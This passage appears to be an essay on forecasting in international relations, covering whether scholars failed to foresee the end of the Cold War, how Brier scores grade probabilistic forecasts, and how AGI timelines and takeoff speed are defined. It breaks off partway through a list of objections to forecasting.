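# Aversion to forecasting in international relations, from the end of the Cold War to AI timelines

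## What counts as a forecast in international relations, and how is one scored?

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states, including war, alliances and security. The Cold War, which had occupied much of the field for four decades, ended between 1989 and 1991 with little bloodshed, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis soon charged that IR theories had failed to predict it. Later research found that political experts in general forecast poorly. According to a common account, these two failures led the scholars who review articles for IR journals to distrust claims about the future, which in turn led to a cold reception for arguments about when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. This is plausible, but each causal step could be wrong. For instance, scholars may have avoided forecasts long before 1989, or they may doubt AI forecasts for reasons unrelated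 to the Soviet Union.

### From the Polish election to the end of the Soviet Union

The Cold War set the United States and its NATO allies against the Soviet Union and the communist governments of Eastern Europe, most of which belonged to a rival alliance, the Warsaw Pact. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, gave up the policy of using force to keep those governments in power, according to the US State Department's history *Fall of Communism in Eastern Europe, 1989*. On 4 June 1989 Poland held its first partially free elections in four decades, and the opposition led by the Solidarity trade union won all but one of the freely contested seats, according to Fox News' *Key dates in the collapse of communism across Eastern Europe in 1989*. A Solidarity adviser became prime minister on 24 August. Hungary opened its western border to East German refugees on 11 September,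 and the Berlin Wall fell on the night of 9 November. By the end of December the communist governments of Czechoslovakia and Romania had also fallen, Romania's after armed fighting.

The Soviet Union itself lasted two more years. The chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *The Final Curtain* runs from 7 February 1990, when the Communist Party gave up its monopoly of power, through German reunification that October, to 19 August 1991, when eight hardliners announced that they had taken over in Moscow. Their coup collapsed within two days. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and Gorbachev resigned as its president on 25 December. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2021) show that the George H. W. Bush administration backed Gorbachev and the Union throughout 1991 because it feared a violent break-up in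 a country full of nuclear weapons.

It is hard to say when the Cold War ended. Bush and Gorbachev hailed its end at a summit off Malta in December 1989, while the State Department's historians tie it to the collapse of communism in the Soviet Union as well as in Eastern Europe. The complaint that nobody predicted the end of the Cold War therefore combines the fall of the Berlin Wall, the end of the superpower rivalry and the dissolution of the Soviet Union. A scholar could have expected one of these events but not another.

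Three schools dominated the theoretical argument about these events. Structural realists, who follow Kenneth Waltz, hold that the distribution of power among states shapes how they behave, because no higher authority keeps order. Liberals hold that forms of government, trade and international institutions also matter a great deal, and can make lasting cooperation possible. Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities shape what states want and whom they fear.

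### Four things scholars call prediction

IR scholars were interested in forecasting before the events of 1989 surprised them. In *Forecasting in international relations* (1974), published in the first volume of the journal *International Interactions*, the political scientist Nazli Choucri listed four goals a forecaster might have, from prophecy to planning for the immediate future, and allowed that a forecast could be about the past. This breadth has caused trouble ever since, because scholars use "prediction" for at least four different things, and a reply about one often doesn't address the others.

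One is the theoretical prediction: what a theory implies a researcher should observe, often in cases long over. Waltz's theory implies that states will tend to balance, meaning that they arm or form alliances against a stronger power. To test it a scholar might ask whether the European states did so in the decades before 1939. When Waltz and the political scientist John Vasquez argued in 1997 about prediction as a test of theory, this was the sense they both had in mind. As Ward (2016), in *Can We Predict Politics?*, points out, neither meant a forecast, and most of the "predictions" in their exchange concerned the early twentieth century. (Waltz thought that explaining and forecasting were different jobs in any case.)

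Tests on old cases are weak because the theorist already knows how the cases came out. Vasquez complained that defenders of balancing kept amending the idea in ways that protected it from refutation. Statistical modellers have a partial remedy, the out-of-sample test, in which they check a model on cases they did not use to build it. Ward reports that Ted Gurr and Mark Lichbach did this in 1986, using only data from around 1970 to project days of protest and protest deaths in ten countries for 1971 to 1975.

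A forecast in the strict sense is a claim, made before the event, about what will happen by a stated time. On 13 September 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev that the Soviet Union had no more than two or three months before it began to disintegrate irreversibly. The agreement dissolving it came 86 days later, and the National Security Archive credits him with being right almost to the day. (Its introduction to the documents gives his figure as three or four months, which would still be roughly right.) Baker's forecast was good but hard to grade. He gave no probability, and he had a reason to sound alarmed because he was urging Yakovlev to speed up reform. An observer could also date the start of an irreversible disintegration to the August coup as easily as to December. A memo that prepared Bush for his last summit with Gorbachev, in October,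 said that prospects for a political union "seem nil", which is close to a probability of zero, but it set no date.

In forecasting tournaments, many people give probabilities and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The people who write the questions try to close both gaps. Ward quotes one such question, about the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog: "Will Iran sign an IAEA Structured Approach document before June 1, 2014?" An outsider can look up the outcome, the deadline is fixed, and someone other than the forecaster decides what happened.

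Conditional claims make up another large share of what IR scholars write about the future. The best-known example from the period is *Back to the Future* (1990), by John Mearsheimer, a structural realist at the University of Chicago. He argued that if Soviet troops left Eastern Europe, American and British troops left Germany, and both alliances stopped functioning, major crises and war in Europe would become markedly more likely than in the previous 45 years, though probably not as frequent as in the first half of the century. He reasoned that three conditions had kept the peace since 1945: power lay with two states, they were roughly equal in military strength, and each had a large nuclear arsenal. Without the two superpowers, Europe would go back to having several major powers, an arrangement he thought more prone to war.

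Mearsheimer said he was not arguing that this complete end to the Cold War was inevitable, and he called a halfway outcome quite likely too. That makes his claim difficult to score. NATO did not dissolve and American troops stayed in Germany, so the condition for his forecast was never fully met, and neither the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s nor the long peace among the western powers settles whether he was right. He still valued forecasting. He wrote that predictions of events about to unfold are the best tests of social science theories, and that people who make them should expect hindsight to reveal their mistakes.

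Scenarios commit their authors to the least. The US National Intelligence Council has published *Global Trends* every four years since 1997, and the March 2021 edition ends with *Scenarios for 2040*, which describes five possible worlds. In "Separate Silos", globalisation breaks down and states shelter in economic and security blocs, while in "A World Adrift", China is the leading state but doesn't dominate the globe. The council says the five are "not intended to be predictions" and gives none of them a probability, so if none comes about, nobody will have been wrong. Planners may still find them useful for imagining what they would do in each case, but they can't be used to find out who understands world politics. In the same document, the council also projects demographic and economic trends with what it calls reasonable confidence, and those projections could turn out to be wrong.

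### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to questions with deadlines builds a record that others can check. She is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

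The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who said 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.64 and the second still scores 0.25.

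| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so. Her expected score worsens to 0.30 if she rounds up to 100% to sound decisive, and to 0.25 if she hedges by saying 50%.

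A single good score shows very little about a forecaster's skill. The forecaster who said 80% beat the one who said 50%, but if the event was really a coin toss, she was lucky. Over many such questions her average score would be worse, at 0.34 against the other's 0.25. A single bad score can't prove a probability wrong either, unless the forecast was 0% or 100%, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Testing any other probability takes many forecasts. If ten unconnected events each had an 80% chance, five or fewer of them would happen only about 3% of the time, so a record like that would be good reason to doubt the forecasts.

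Suppose a scholar had said in January 1989 that the Berlin Wall had a 5% chance of opening by December. Her Brier score on that question would have been 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. But someone who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated upheavals should expect about one of them to happen, and we would need to see her other nineteen forecasts to tell whether this was the one. The opening is some evidence in favor of a colleague who had said 20%, since his forecast made it four times as likely, but it can't settle which of them understood East Germany better. Scholars who published no probabilities left nothing to score.

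A forecaster can also get a good Brier score on rare events without identifying where they are more likely. If coups happen in 2% of country-years (one country observed for one year), a forecaster who says 2% for every country every year will be perfectly calibrated and average a Brier score of about 0.02. Analysts therefore compare a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is the frequency of the event in comparable cases. Ward illustrates why base rates matter with a protest of a thousand people in Cairo's Tahrir Square, which means something different if such protests happen monthly than if they are unusual. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same version of the formula. On yes-or-no questions, Brier's original formula gives exactly twice the figure used here, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 instead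 of 0.25.

The arithmetic for scoring forecasts has been available since 1950, but IR scholars rarely applied it to their own claims. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied it to political experts' forecasts after becoming frustrated with pundits who explained away their failed predictions.

### How a manuscript gets into an IR journal

If reviewers did turn against forecasts, they would have done so through peer review, the process by which journals decide what to print. An editor reads a manuscript first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor typically sends it to two or three scholars who work on the subject. At most IR journals the author and the reviewers do not learn each other's names. Each reviewer writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Immediate acceptance is rare, and a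 manuscript that isn't rejected in the first round usually gets an invitation to revise and resubmit. The author then answers the criticisms, and the reviewers may read it again. The process commonly takes many months, sometimes more than a year.

The confidentiality of peer review makes it hard to test the claim that the field was scared off forecasting. Journals almost never publish referee reports, so if a reviewer called a paper "too speculative" in 1995, only the editor and the author saw the comment. A shortage of forecasts in published articles could mean that reviewers or editors rejected them, or that authors never wrote them because they expected rejection or weren't interested. Even the words "too speculative" would not show that a reviewer disliked forecasts, since the reviewer might have meant that a particular forecast had no argument behind it.

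The other feature is delay, which would discourage forecasts with specific dates even if reviewers welcomed them. A forecast about next spring may be out of date before it is published. Ward could find only one published prediction about the first Iraq War, by Claudio Cioffi-Revilla, and the article came out in 1996, five years after the 1991 war.

### AGI, timelines and takeoff

The AI arguments that IR scholars meet in these reviews rest on three terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, whereas narrow AI works only within particular tasks. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and propose defining it by the standard of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning,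 working memory and speed, weight each at 10%, and test AI systems with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. They leave out physical skills and say their measure does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. "A 50% chance of AGI by 2035" has a probability and a deadline, like a forecast in a tournament, but timelines often don't define the outcome clearly enough for two observers to agree on whether it has happened. A system could meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues while most office work still needed people, and two forecasters who had both said "AGI" would then disagree about whose forecast was more accurate.

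Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the dispute is about its speed. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up the development of better ones, a feedback loop that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines a soft takeoff in its entry *AI Takeoff* as one that lasts years or decades, and a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months.

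Writers also differ on when takeoff begins. The LessWrong entry measures it from about human level. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends when AI could automate all of them. If AI took eight years to get from 20% to 100% and then became vastly superhuman within a month, the takeoff would last eight years by the report's measure but be a hard takeoff by LessWrong's.

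A claim about takeoff speed is conditional, like Mearsheimer's about Europe: once AI reaches a certain level, the remaining progress will take a given number of months or years. An IR scholar can therefore ask what a hard takeoff would do to the balance of power without having a view on when AI will reach that level. The claim can't be scored until the condition is met, but if takeoff is measured from the point when AI can do 20% of tasks, observers could begin checking before anyone has built AGI.

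## Did international relations theory fail to foresee the end of the Cold War?

Gaddis published his charge in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1992–93, about a year after Gorbachev resigned. He had borrowed from IR theory in his own books on the Cold War, and he aimed his sharpest criticism at North American scholars who wanted to make the study of world politics a science.

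Gaddis examined three approaches, which J. David Singer's *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* lists as behavioral, structural and evolutionary. Behaviorists, Singer among them, gather data on many states over long periods and look for regularities, for instance in how crises turn into wars. Structural theorists such as Waltz start from the distribution of power. Evolutionary theorists look for long-run patterns in the history of the whole international system. Singer complained that these categories overlap, since the first is a method, the second a choice of what to measure and the third a view of history, and he thought he belonged in all three.

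Gaddis held that any approach claiming both foresight and competence should have foreseen an event this big. The political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, note that he cited the physicist Stephen Hawking and the realist Hans Morgenthau in support of prediction as a test of theory. None of the three approaches passed that test, and he concluded that the scientific approach had forecast the future no better than the older methods it set out to replace. According to Kitchen's (2010) summary of the article in *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, Gaddis blamed a deterministic idea of science, which IR scholars held on to while scientists themselves were coming to accept unpredictability.

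"No better" is a modest claim, and I know of nothing in the record that refutes it. It is harder to show that the scientific method caused the failure, because the people who used other methods were surprised too. Singer points to the historians, and to Paul Kennedy in particular, who predicted in 1987 that the Soviet empire would continue as a heavily armed superpower. The CIA and the Western press did little better. Gaddis had also been caught out. As Stephanson, in *Simplicissimus*, observes, he had celebrated the stability of the Cold War in *The Long Peace* (1986) just as it was coming to an end. (In a 1987 article he did wonder whether the spread of democracy, especially inside the Soviet Union, might end the Cold War, and remarked that stranger things had happened.)

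Replies to Gaddis often address different events. Singer separates the demise of the Soviet state from the end of its armed rivalry with the United States, and treats the shift in Soviet foreign policy as the link between the two. IR theorists study relations between states, so it seems fair to judge them on whether they foresaw the end of the rivalry. Whether the Communist Party would lose power in Moscow was a question for specialists on Soviet politics, then called Sovietologists, whose record needs to be judged separately.

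### The questions scholars didn't ask

Ted Hopf replied in a 1993 letter to *International Security*, "Getting the End of the Cold War Wrong". According to Kitchen, his criticism went deeper than Gaddis's because he blamed the theories less than the sociology of the discipline, which kept scholars from asking the right questions. Singer cites Hopf for the similar point that conventional wisdom in both East and West did not allow for a Soviet retreat and gave people few incentives to think about one.

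Singer's account supports Hopf. He concedes that behaviorists had the best tools for spotting the change but that few of them were looking at the Soviet Union. He suspects, though he hadn't counted the articles, that most authors in the four most quantitative journals were searching for regularities across many states and a century or more of history. He also remembers discussing with colleagues, on and off for years, a study of how armed rivalries have wound down since 1815, but none of them carried it out.

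He also describes why someone might have avoided the question. Scholars of military strategy had security clearances, consulting fees and research contracts to protect, and nobody wanted to seem soft on communism. There was also prejudice against cold warriors. In 1985 Singer and several others declined invitations to a conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia" because the Unification Church (the "Moonies") sponsored it and many participants were ardent cold warriors. After reading the four volumes that came out of the conference, he decided that he owed the organisers an apology.

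If Hopf is right, most IR theorists had made no forecast for the end of the Cold War to refute. I find this persuasive as a description, but it is a convenient excuse for someone in Singer's position, since a method that nobody applied can't be shown to have failed. Theory also affects which questions look worth asking. The political scientist John Mueller told Ray and Russett in 1994 that realism in all its forms ("neo, structural, quasi, crypto, semi, defensive, last-ditch, kinky, etc.") had made people focus on the wrong dynamic for decades and ignore domestic politics. If Mueller is right, Hopf's explanation is hard to separate from Gaddis's.

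### Poor information or poor interpretation

Kitchen reads an earlier essay by Michael Cox as implying that the failure came from poor information rather than poor theory. Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, gives a different account, which focuses on Western writers on the Soviet system rather than on realism. Their theories of the system as a living alternative to market capitalism led most of them to conclude that it would probably endure, whatever its problems. Cox thinks few analysts could have predicted what happened.

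The difference matters because better data would correct poor information but not a poor interpretation. Some of the data were bad. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) reports that by the 1970s the conventional estimate, which the CIA shared, put Soviet national output at about 60% of American output, and that Soviet officials and scholars later showed this to be untenable. But contrary evidence was in print. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, a combination found in no other country. In *Who Saw the Collapse of the USSR Coming?* (Ferreira Marques, 2021), the historian Sergey Radchenko says that few people predicted the collapse because the country looked from outside like a mighty military power with an extensive security apparatus.

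Even perfect economic figures might not have been enough to foresee the end of the Cold War. In *Writing Russia's Future*, Bacon warns against treating an economic forecast as a political one. He cites the economic historian Mark Harrison, who argues that the Soviet economy was stable until it collapsed and that the first shock was political, the dismantling of the command system. An analyst who knew the true size of Soviet output in 1985 would have known that the country was poorer than it looked, but not that its leader would let Eastern Europe go.

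### Ray and Russett's conditional predictions

Ray and Russett accept that a useful theory should yield accurate predictions, partly because nobody can adjust a prediction to fit events that haven't happened yet. But they think a scientific prediction is conditional, as Mearsheimer's claim about Europe was. They regard an unconditional statement about what will happen, such as "World War III will begin at 2 p.m. on 11 October 1997", as prophecy.

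They cite three related lines of work as a basis for better predictions. The first is a model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which treats a political decision as a contest between players who each pursue their own interests. The second is the knowledge of area specialists, who can identify the players for the model and what they want. The third is democratic peace theory, which starts from the finding that democracies rarely if ever fight one another.

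Bueno de Mesquita's model has a long list of forecasts to its name, many of them produced by a company he co-founded, but it doesn't help much here. The company forecast the break-up of the Soviet Union only once the coup of August 1991 had begun. (Gaddis himself warmed to the approach. In 1995, after discussing a simulation of the Cold War with Bueno de Mesquita, he called it "an important advance over earlier approaches to predictive modelling".)

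Democratic peace theory has a better claim to having foreseen the end of the Cold War. If democracies don't fight each other, then tension should fall when the autocratic side of a confrontation becomes more democratic. In a 1981 textbook, Russett and Harvey Starr warned that liberalisation in the Soviet Union could revive separatist movements among its nationalities and break up what they called the world's last great colonial empire. In mid-1988 Russett wrote that as Soviet ideology and practice shifted, the transformation of international relations could begin. Ray and Russett use published ratings to check whether the Soviet Union did become more democratic. On the Polity index of democracy, which runs from 0 to 10, it scored 0 in 1986, 5 in 1989 and 7 in 1991.

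The order of events is less clear-cut than those scores suggest, because the two superpowers signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, before the first competitive Soviet elections. Russett's forecast was also conditional. He said what liberalisation might do but did not predict that it would come, and nearly everyone was surprised when it did. The forecast was still useful, since a reader who took it seriously in 1985 would have known which changes in Moscow to watch for.

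An anonymous reviewer of Ray and Russett's article asked how their "conditional prediction" differed from the explanations realists were offering after the Cold War ended. Ray and Russett printed the question in a footnote and answered that realism had generally led people to expect a violent end, that the shift in power realists relied on had arguably come only after the Cold War was over, and that Russett had written his prediction beforehand. The third answer seems to me the strongest.

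### Realist explanations after the event

William Wohlforth was the realist they had in mind. In a 1994–95 article he argued that leaders who see their state's power falling may retrench without a fight, and that Soviet leaders did so. He was franker about realism's weaknesses than many other realists. He admitted that realist theories are indeterminate, meaning they allow more than one outcome, and claimed only that the alternatives are as indeterminate or more so and explain less. Kitchen considers this the most perceptive realist defence because Wohlforth also criticised fellow realists for thinking that the end of the Cold War did not weaken their theory if a realist explanation was possible.

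Some critics thought the main problem was this indeterminacy. If realism can accommodate a Soviet retreat as easily as a Soviet war, then, as the political scientist Kenneth Oye put it, neither the end of the Cold War nor any other sequence of events can test it. Others thought that it had been tested and had failed. Gaddis wrote in 1992 that the world's second most powerful state had voluntarily given up power, although according to IR theory this could never happen. The two complaints can't both be true of the same theory, but "realism" covers a family of theories, some of which make less definite predictions than others.

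Scholars argued for years over whether economic decline or the ideas of Gorbachev's circle did more to end the rivalry. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks stressed material pressure, and English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that they had left out the influence of the Soviet "new thinkers". In *No one loves a realist explanation*, Wohlforth (2011) reviewed his own work and concluded that realist explanations had held up over time and against new evidence, though almost all scholars writing on the subject dismissed or denounced them. He had a stake in that conclusion. Even if he is right, he has defended realism as an explanation of the past, whereas Gaddis's complaint was that international relations theory had failed to foresee the end of the Cold War.

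### Who did expect it?

Mueller came closest among IR scholars to predicting the end of the Cold War. In March 1986 he told the annual convention of the International Studies Association that the US–Soviet confrontation "could be on the verge of terminal improvement" and that the Cold War might eventually end, because the Soviet Union had strong incentives to give up on world revolution. Ray and Russett would have liked to credit theory for this forecast, but they attribute it mostly to wisdom and intuition.

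More people foresaw the end of the Soviet Union itself. The most famous is Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident whose essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* was published in the West as a book in 1970. According to Majalla, he thought outsiders were wrong to sort Soviet society into ideological camps and should ask instead who felt threatened by change and who wanted to hasten it. He saw that falling living standards and growing nationalism were weakening the state. But more than half of the essay is about a war with China that he expected to be the main cause of the collapse. That war never happened, and the Soviet Union ended seven years after his date, through a process quite unlike the one he described.

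The French scholar Emmanuel Todd argued in *La chute finale* (1976) that the Soviet sphere was decomposing. Like Feshbach, he drew on demographic signs, above all rising infant mortality. He was right about the decay and the outcome, but he didn't name a year.

Randall Collins, an American sociologist, had the most explicit theory. In Collins (1986), *The future decline of the Russian Empire*, a chapter based on an essay from about 1980, he measured a state's power by whether its government can concentrate more military force at any point inside its borders than a rival can. He argued that the Soviet Union had expanded until it lost the advantage of an edge position, with enemies on few sides, and had a border too long to defend. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, writes that Collins forecast a collapse within 30 to 50 years, or between about 2010 and 2030, but it came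 after about 11 years. Collins also wrote that changes of borders and imperial control almost always involve wars, including internal ones, and that geopolitical patterns take at least fifty years to play out, but the Soviet empire broke up quickly and with little fighting.

Collins predicted the event correctly but expected it decades too late, and he may have been right for the wrong reason. Tsirel thinks Collins identified an important part of the process, but that the most important part lay in the Marxist promise that socialism would win economically. Sanderson (1995), a fellow sociologist, confirmed in *re: collapse*, a message to a mailing list, that Collins had made the prediction in advance, but allowed that it might have been luck.

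None of them came as close as Bernard Levin, a British newspaper columnist with no theory. In 1977 Levin forecast a new Russian revolution "in which no shot will be fired". He wrote that it would be the work of apparently loyal officials who had admitted the truth about their country to themselves and were rising through the party, as Gorbachev was at the time. He said it was neither possible nor useful to guess when, but "for neatness' sake" he suggested 14 July 1989, the two-hundredth anniversary of the storming of the Bastille. Bacon, who recounts the forecast, notes that there were some shots, strikes and barricades, though remarkably few.

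We can't learn much from Levin's forecast, because so many people predicted the fall of the Soviet regime that some were bound to land near the truth. Bacon quotes a scholar who wrote in 1972 that predicting the regime's fall had been a favourite academic pastime for over half a century, and that probably no other regime had survived so many prophecies of catastrophe. Almost all the people who came close are famous for a single forecast. Even Singer was nearly right about the date in a 1986 article, where he imagined the Cold War ending in 1988 after the Soviets chose not to retaliate for an American nuclear strike on East Germany.

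### Missing the date and ruling out the event

Suppose an analyst had given the Soviet Union a 2% chance of collapsing in every year from 1947 to 1991, which makes 45 years. If it has a 98% chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 40%. So she would have implied a 60% chance of collapse at some point:

$$1 - 0.98^{45} \approx 0.60$$

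A forecaster who put the risk of Soviet collapse at a constant 2% a year from the start of 1947 would have given the Soviet Union a 41% chance of lasting 44 years, so its survival to the end of 1990 was consistent with her forecast. Anyone who took her to be predicting collapse would have thought her wrong for those 44 years and right only in 1991, but a constant annual risk did not imply that the collapse would come in any particular year.

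Yearly Brier scores barely distinguish her from a colleague who said 0% every year. She averages about 0.0217 and he averages 0.0222. It is more revealing to ask how likely each forecaster made the history that actually occurred, 44 years of survival followed by a collapse. Her forecasts gave that sequence a probability of about 0.8%. Someone who said 10% a year, and so was always expecting the end soon, gave it about 0.1%, and so did someone who said 0.1% a year. Her colleague gave it zero. (I chose 2% knowing the answer, since one collapse in 45 years is a rate of about 2.2%. Nobody could have been sure of that figure in 1947, and a good analyst would have raised it after 1985.)

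The example separates two things people mean when they say scholars failed to predict the collapse. One is that scholars didn't name the date, which is a failure only if somebody could reasonably have done so. Lipset and Bence think nobody could. They borrow the sociologist Daniel Bell's distinction between slow social change, which an analyst can track, and political decisions, which depend on accident and folly. The other is that scholars' descriptions of the country in the 1980s ruled out what happened, which Lipset and Bence do consider a failure.

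The other failure is treating the event as impossible, which Lipset and Bence think most specialists did. The Right believed that a totalitarian state's police and propaganda made it impossible to overthrow from within, and the Left agreed for its own reasons. They report that in 1987 virtually all Western experts believed Gorbachev's reforms would have to stay within the Communist system. The British Sovietologist Archie Brown, an optimist about reform, called it unrealistic to expect a full market economy or an end to Soviet attempts to extend influence abroad. William Odom, a senior Soviet analyst in the US Army, was more sceptical of Gorbachev. Odom wrote that Gorbachev's chances of controlling fundamental change were "virtually nil", and concluded that he must want something smaller.

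Odom's conditional claim held up well. Gorbachev began fundamental change and lost control of it. But Odom wrongly assumed that a Soviet leader would see the danger and hold back, so he ruled out an outcome that his own reasoning had shown was possible.

This evidence is imperfect, because Lipset and Bence chose their quotations knowing how things turned out, and none of the experts gave a probability. A Sovietologist who privately put the risk of collapse at 2% a year would have sounded much like one who put it at zero, since both would have called it very unlikely. But the claims of 1987 were mostly about what the system could never become under Gorbachev, rather than what would happen that year, so I don't think a private estimate of 2% would make them defensible.

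Six of the fourteen specialists who contributed to Zbigniew Brzezinski's 1969 edited volume on the Soviet future treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. By the early 1980s, Bacon writes, such predictions were outside the mainstream. Scholars may have come to believe the Soviet Union was permanent because it had lasted so long, although by the arithmetic above that was weak evidence.

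Most Soviet specialists, then, wrote as if the Cold War would never end, which is a more serious failure than missing the date. A few IR theorists, like Mueller and Russett, had acknowledged in print that it might end. Realists generally expected a declining superpower to resist losing its position, and most of the other theorists hadn't considered how the rivalry might end.

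## Did that failure make scholars and reviewers wary of forecasts?

The surprise of 1989 persuaded some scholars that prediction was the wrong goal, and they argued this in leading journals. It is harder to show that it made the rest of the field wary or changed what reviewers would accept. If it did, forecasts should have become rarer after 1989 and journals less willing to print them.

### Scholars who concluded that politics can't be predicted

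The economist Timur Kuran made an early version of the argument in *Now Out of Never* (1991), a *World Politics* article on the East European revolutions. He argued that people under a repressive government hide what they think, and that each has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first protests alone, which makes 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stops there. But if a small grievance lowers the second person's threshold to 10%, she joins, which makes 20% and brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

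The day before, an outsider would have seen one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens in each society. Kuran concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise people. His argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who names the date of a revolution, but it doesn't rule out estimating a probability, since an observer who can't see the thresholds can still ask how often governments of that kind have fallen. It also applies better to the crowds in Leipzig and Prague than to the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe, which a few men in Moscow decided on.

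Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber made the broader attack in *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000). They thought five decades of well-funded research had produced very little that anyone could rely on. Even the strongest generalisations, such as that neighbouring states are more likely to fight, were in their view close to trivial and had important exceptions. They rejected the excuse that IR was a young science, and saw no reason to expect better from another fifty years of the same work.

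They blamed the field's choice of physics as its model. Physicists can often isolate the thing they study, or pick something like the solar system where outside influences hardly matter. A war has many causes that affect one another, and something outside the theory, such as a leader's death, can always affect the outcome. People also learn, and if leaders come to believe that arms races lead to war, they may act on that belief and end a pattern that had held for decades. So even a true generalisation about wars wouldn't tell a scholar whether a particular crisis will end in one.

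Bernstein and his colleagues thought evolutionary biology was a better model, because biologists can explain how a species came about without claiming they could have forecast it. For the future, they recommended writing several scenarios, each leading from the present to a different outcome. The scholar states which forces she takes as given and which are uncertain, lists the signs that would show which scenario is unfolding, and revises as evidence comes in.

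Three of the four, Stein, Lebow and Weber, had already tried this. In the late 1990s they belonged to a group of fourteen, including Barnett, that wrote scenarios for the relationship between Israelis and Palestinians in 2002. The group included general theorists, modellers and Middle East specialists, and it set out to explore the limits of theory through "forward rather than backward reasoning". These scholars were willing to think about the future but objected to deriving forecasts from general laws. A scholar who has said which signs would favour which scenario is already close to giving probabilities.

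Ward makes a point that weakens their argument, although he doesn't direct it at them. For a long time the weather, which is as open to outside influences as politics, was the standard example of something people could explain but not forecast. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent over two years calculating the weather for a single day, 20 May 1910, and in 1922 he imagined a vast hall of human computers doing such sums fast enough to be useful. Forecasts are now good enough to support a market in contracts on the weather. An obvious objection is that presidents, unlike clouds, can react to forecasts. Ward, who has built a model that forecasts coups, answers that the president of Nigeria already knows his country is fragile, and that we shouldn't give up on forecasting unless such reactions become a real problem. That seems right for coups, but it is less convincing for a surprise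 attack, where a defender who believes the warning may mobilise and the attacker may then call off the attack.

It is unclear how much the events of 1989 influenced the 2000 article. Lebow had co-edited a book on what the end of the Cold War meant for IR theory, so he had the episode in mind. But the complaint covers fifty years of research, and its reasons would apply just as well if Gorbachev had kept control of Eastern Europe by force.

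### Waltz separated explanation from prediction in 1979

Structural realists had an argument against judging theories by their forecasts ten years before the Berlin Wall fell. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz observed that people can reliably predict sunrises and sunsets from past records without a theory of why they happen, and argued that a theory's job is to explain the regularity. By his account, his own theory implied that states would restore a disrupted balance of power, but not which states would act or when. He compared expecting it to explain one state's foreign policy to expecting the theory of gravity to explain the path of a falling leaf.

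The social theorist Jon Elster took a similar view in a 1989 example that Ward quotes. When the price of a good goes up, we can predict that people will buy less of it whatever their motives, because they can afford less. The prediction is safe, but it doesn't tell us their motives, and Elster thought that understanding required knowing them.

Ward blames this way of thinking for the shortage of forecasts in security studies. His explanation is "Two words: Kenneth Waltz." He thinks the distinction between understanding and prediction makes it too easy for theorists to avoid forecasting. People can predict without understanding, as when someone plays pool well without knowing the equations of motion, but Ward doubts that they can understand without being able to predict. Someone who deeply understands how the world works should be able to say something accurate about situations she hasn't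 seen before.

He offers little evidence for his answer. He cites Waltz's 1997 reply to Vasquez, which came too late to explain anything about the 1980s. Waltz's 1979 book would support his answer better. He doesn't show that anyone gave up forecasting because of Waltz. Quantitative scholars like Singer, who had been doing most of the forecasting, were not Waltz's followers. Waltz himself made forecasts in the 1990s.

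Ward is more useful as a witness to what opponents of forecasting say. He lists five objections that people usually raise:

- The world is inherently unpredictable.
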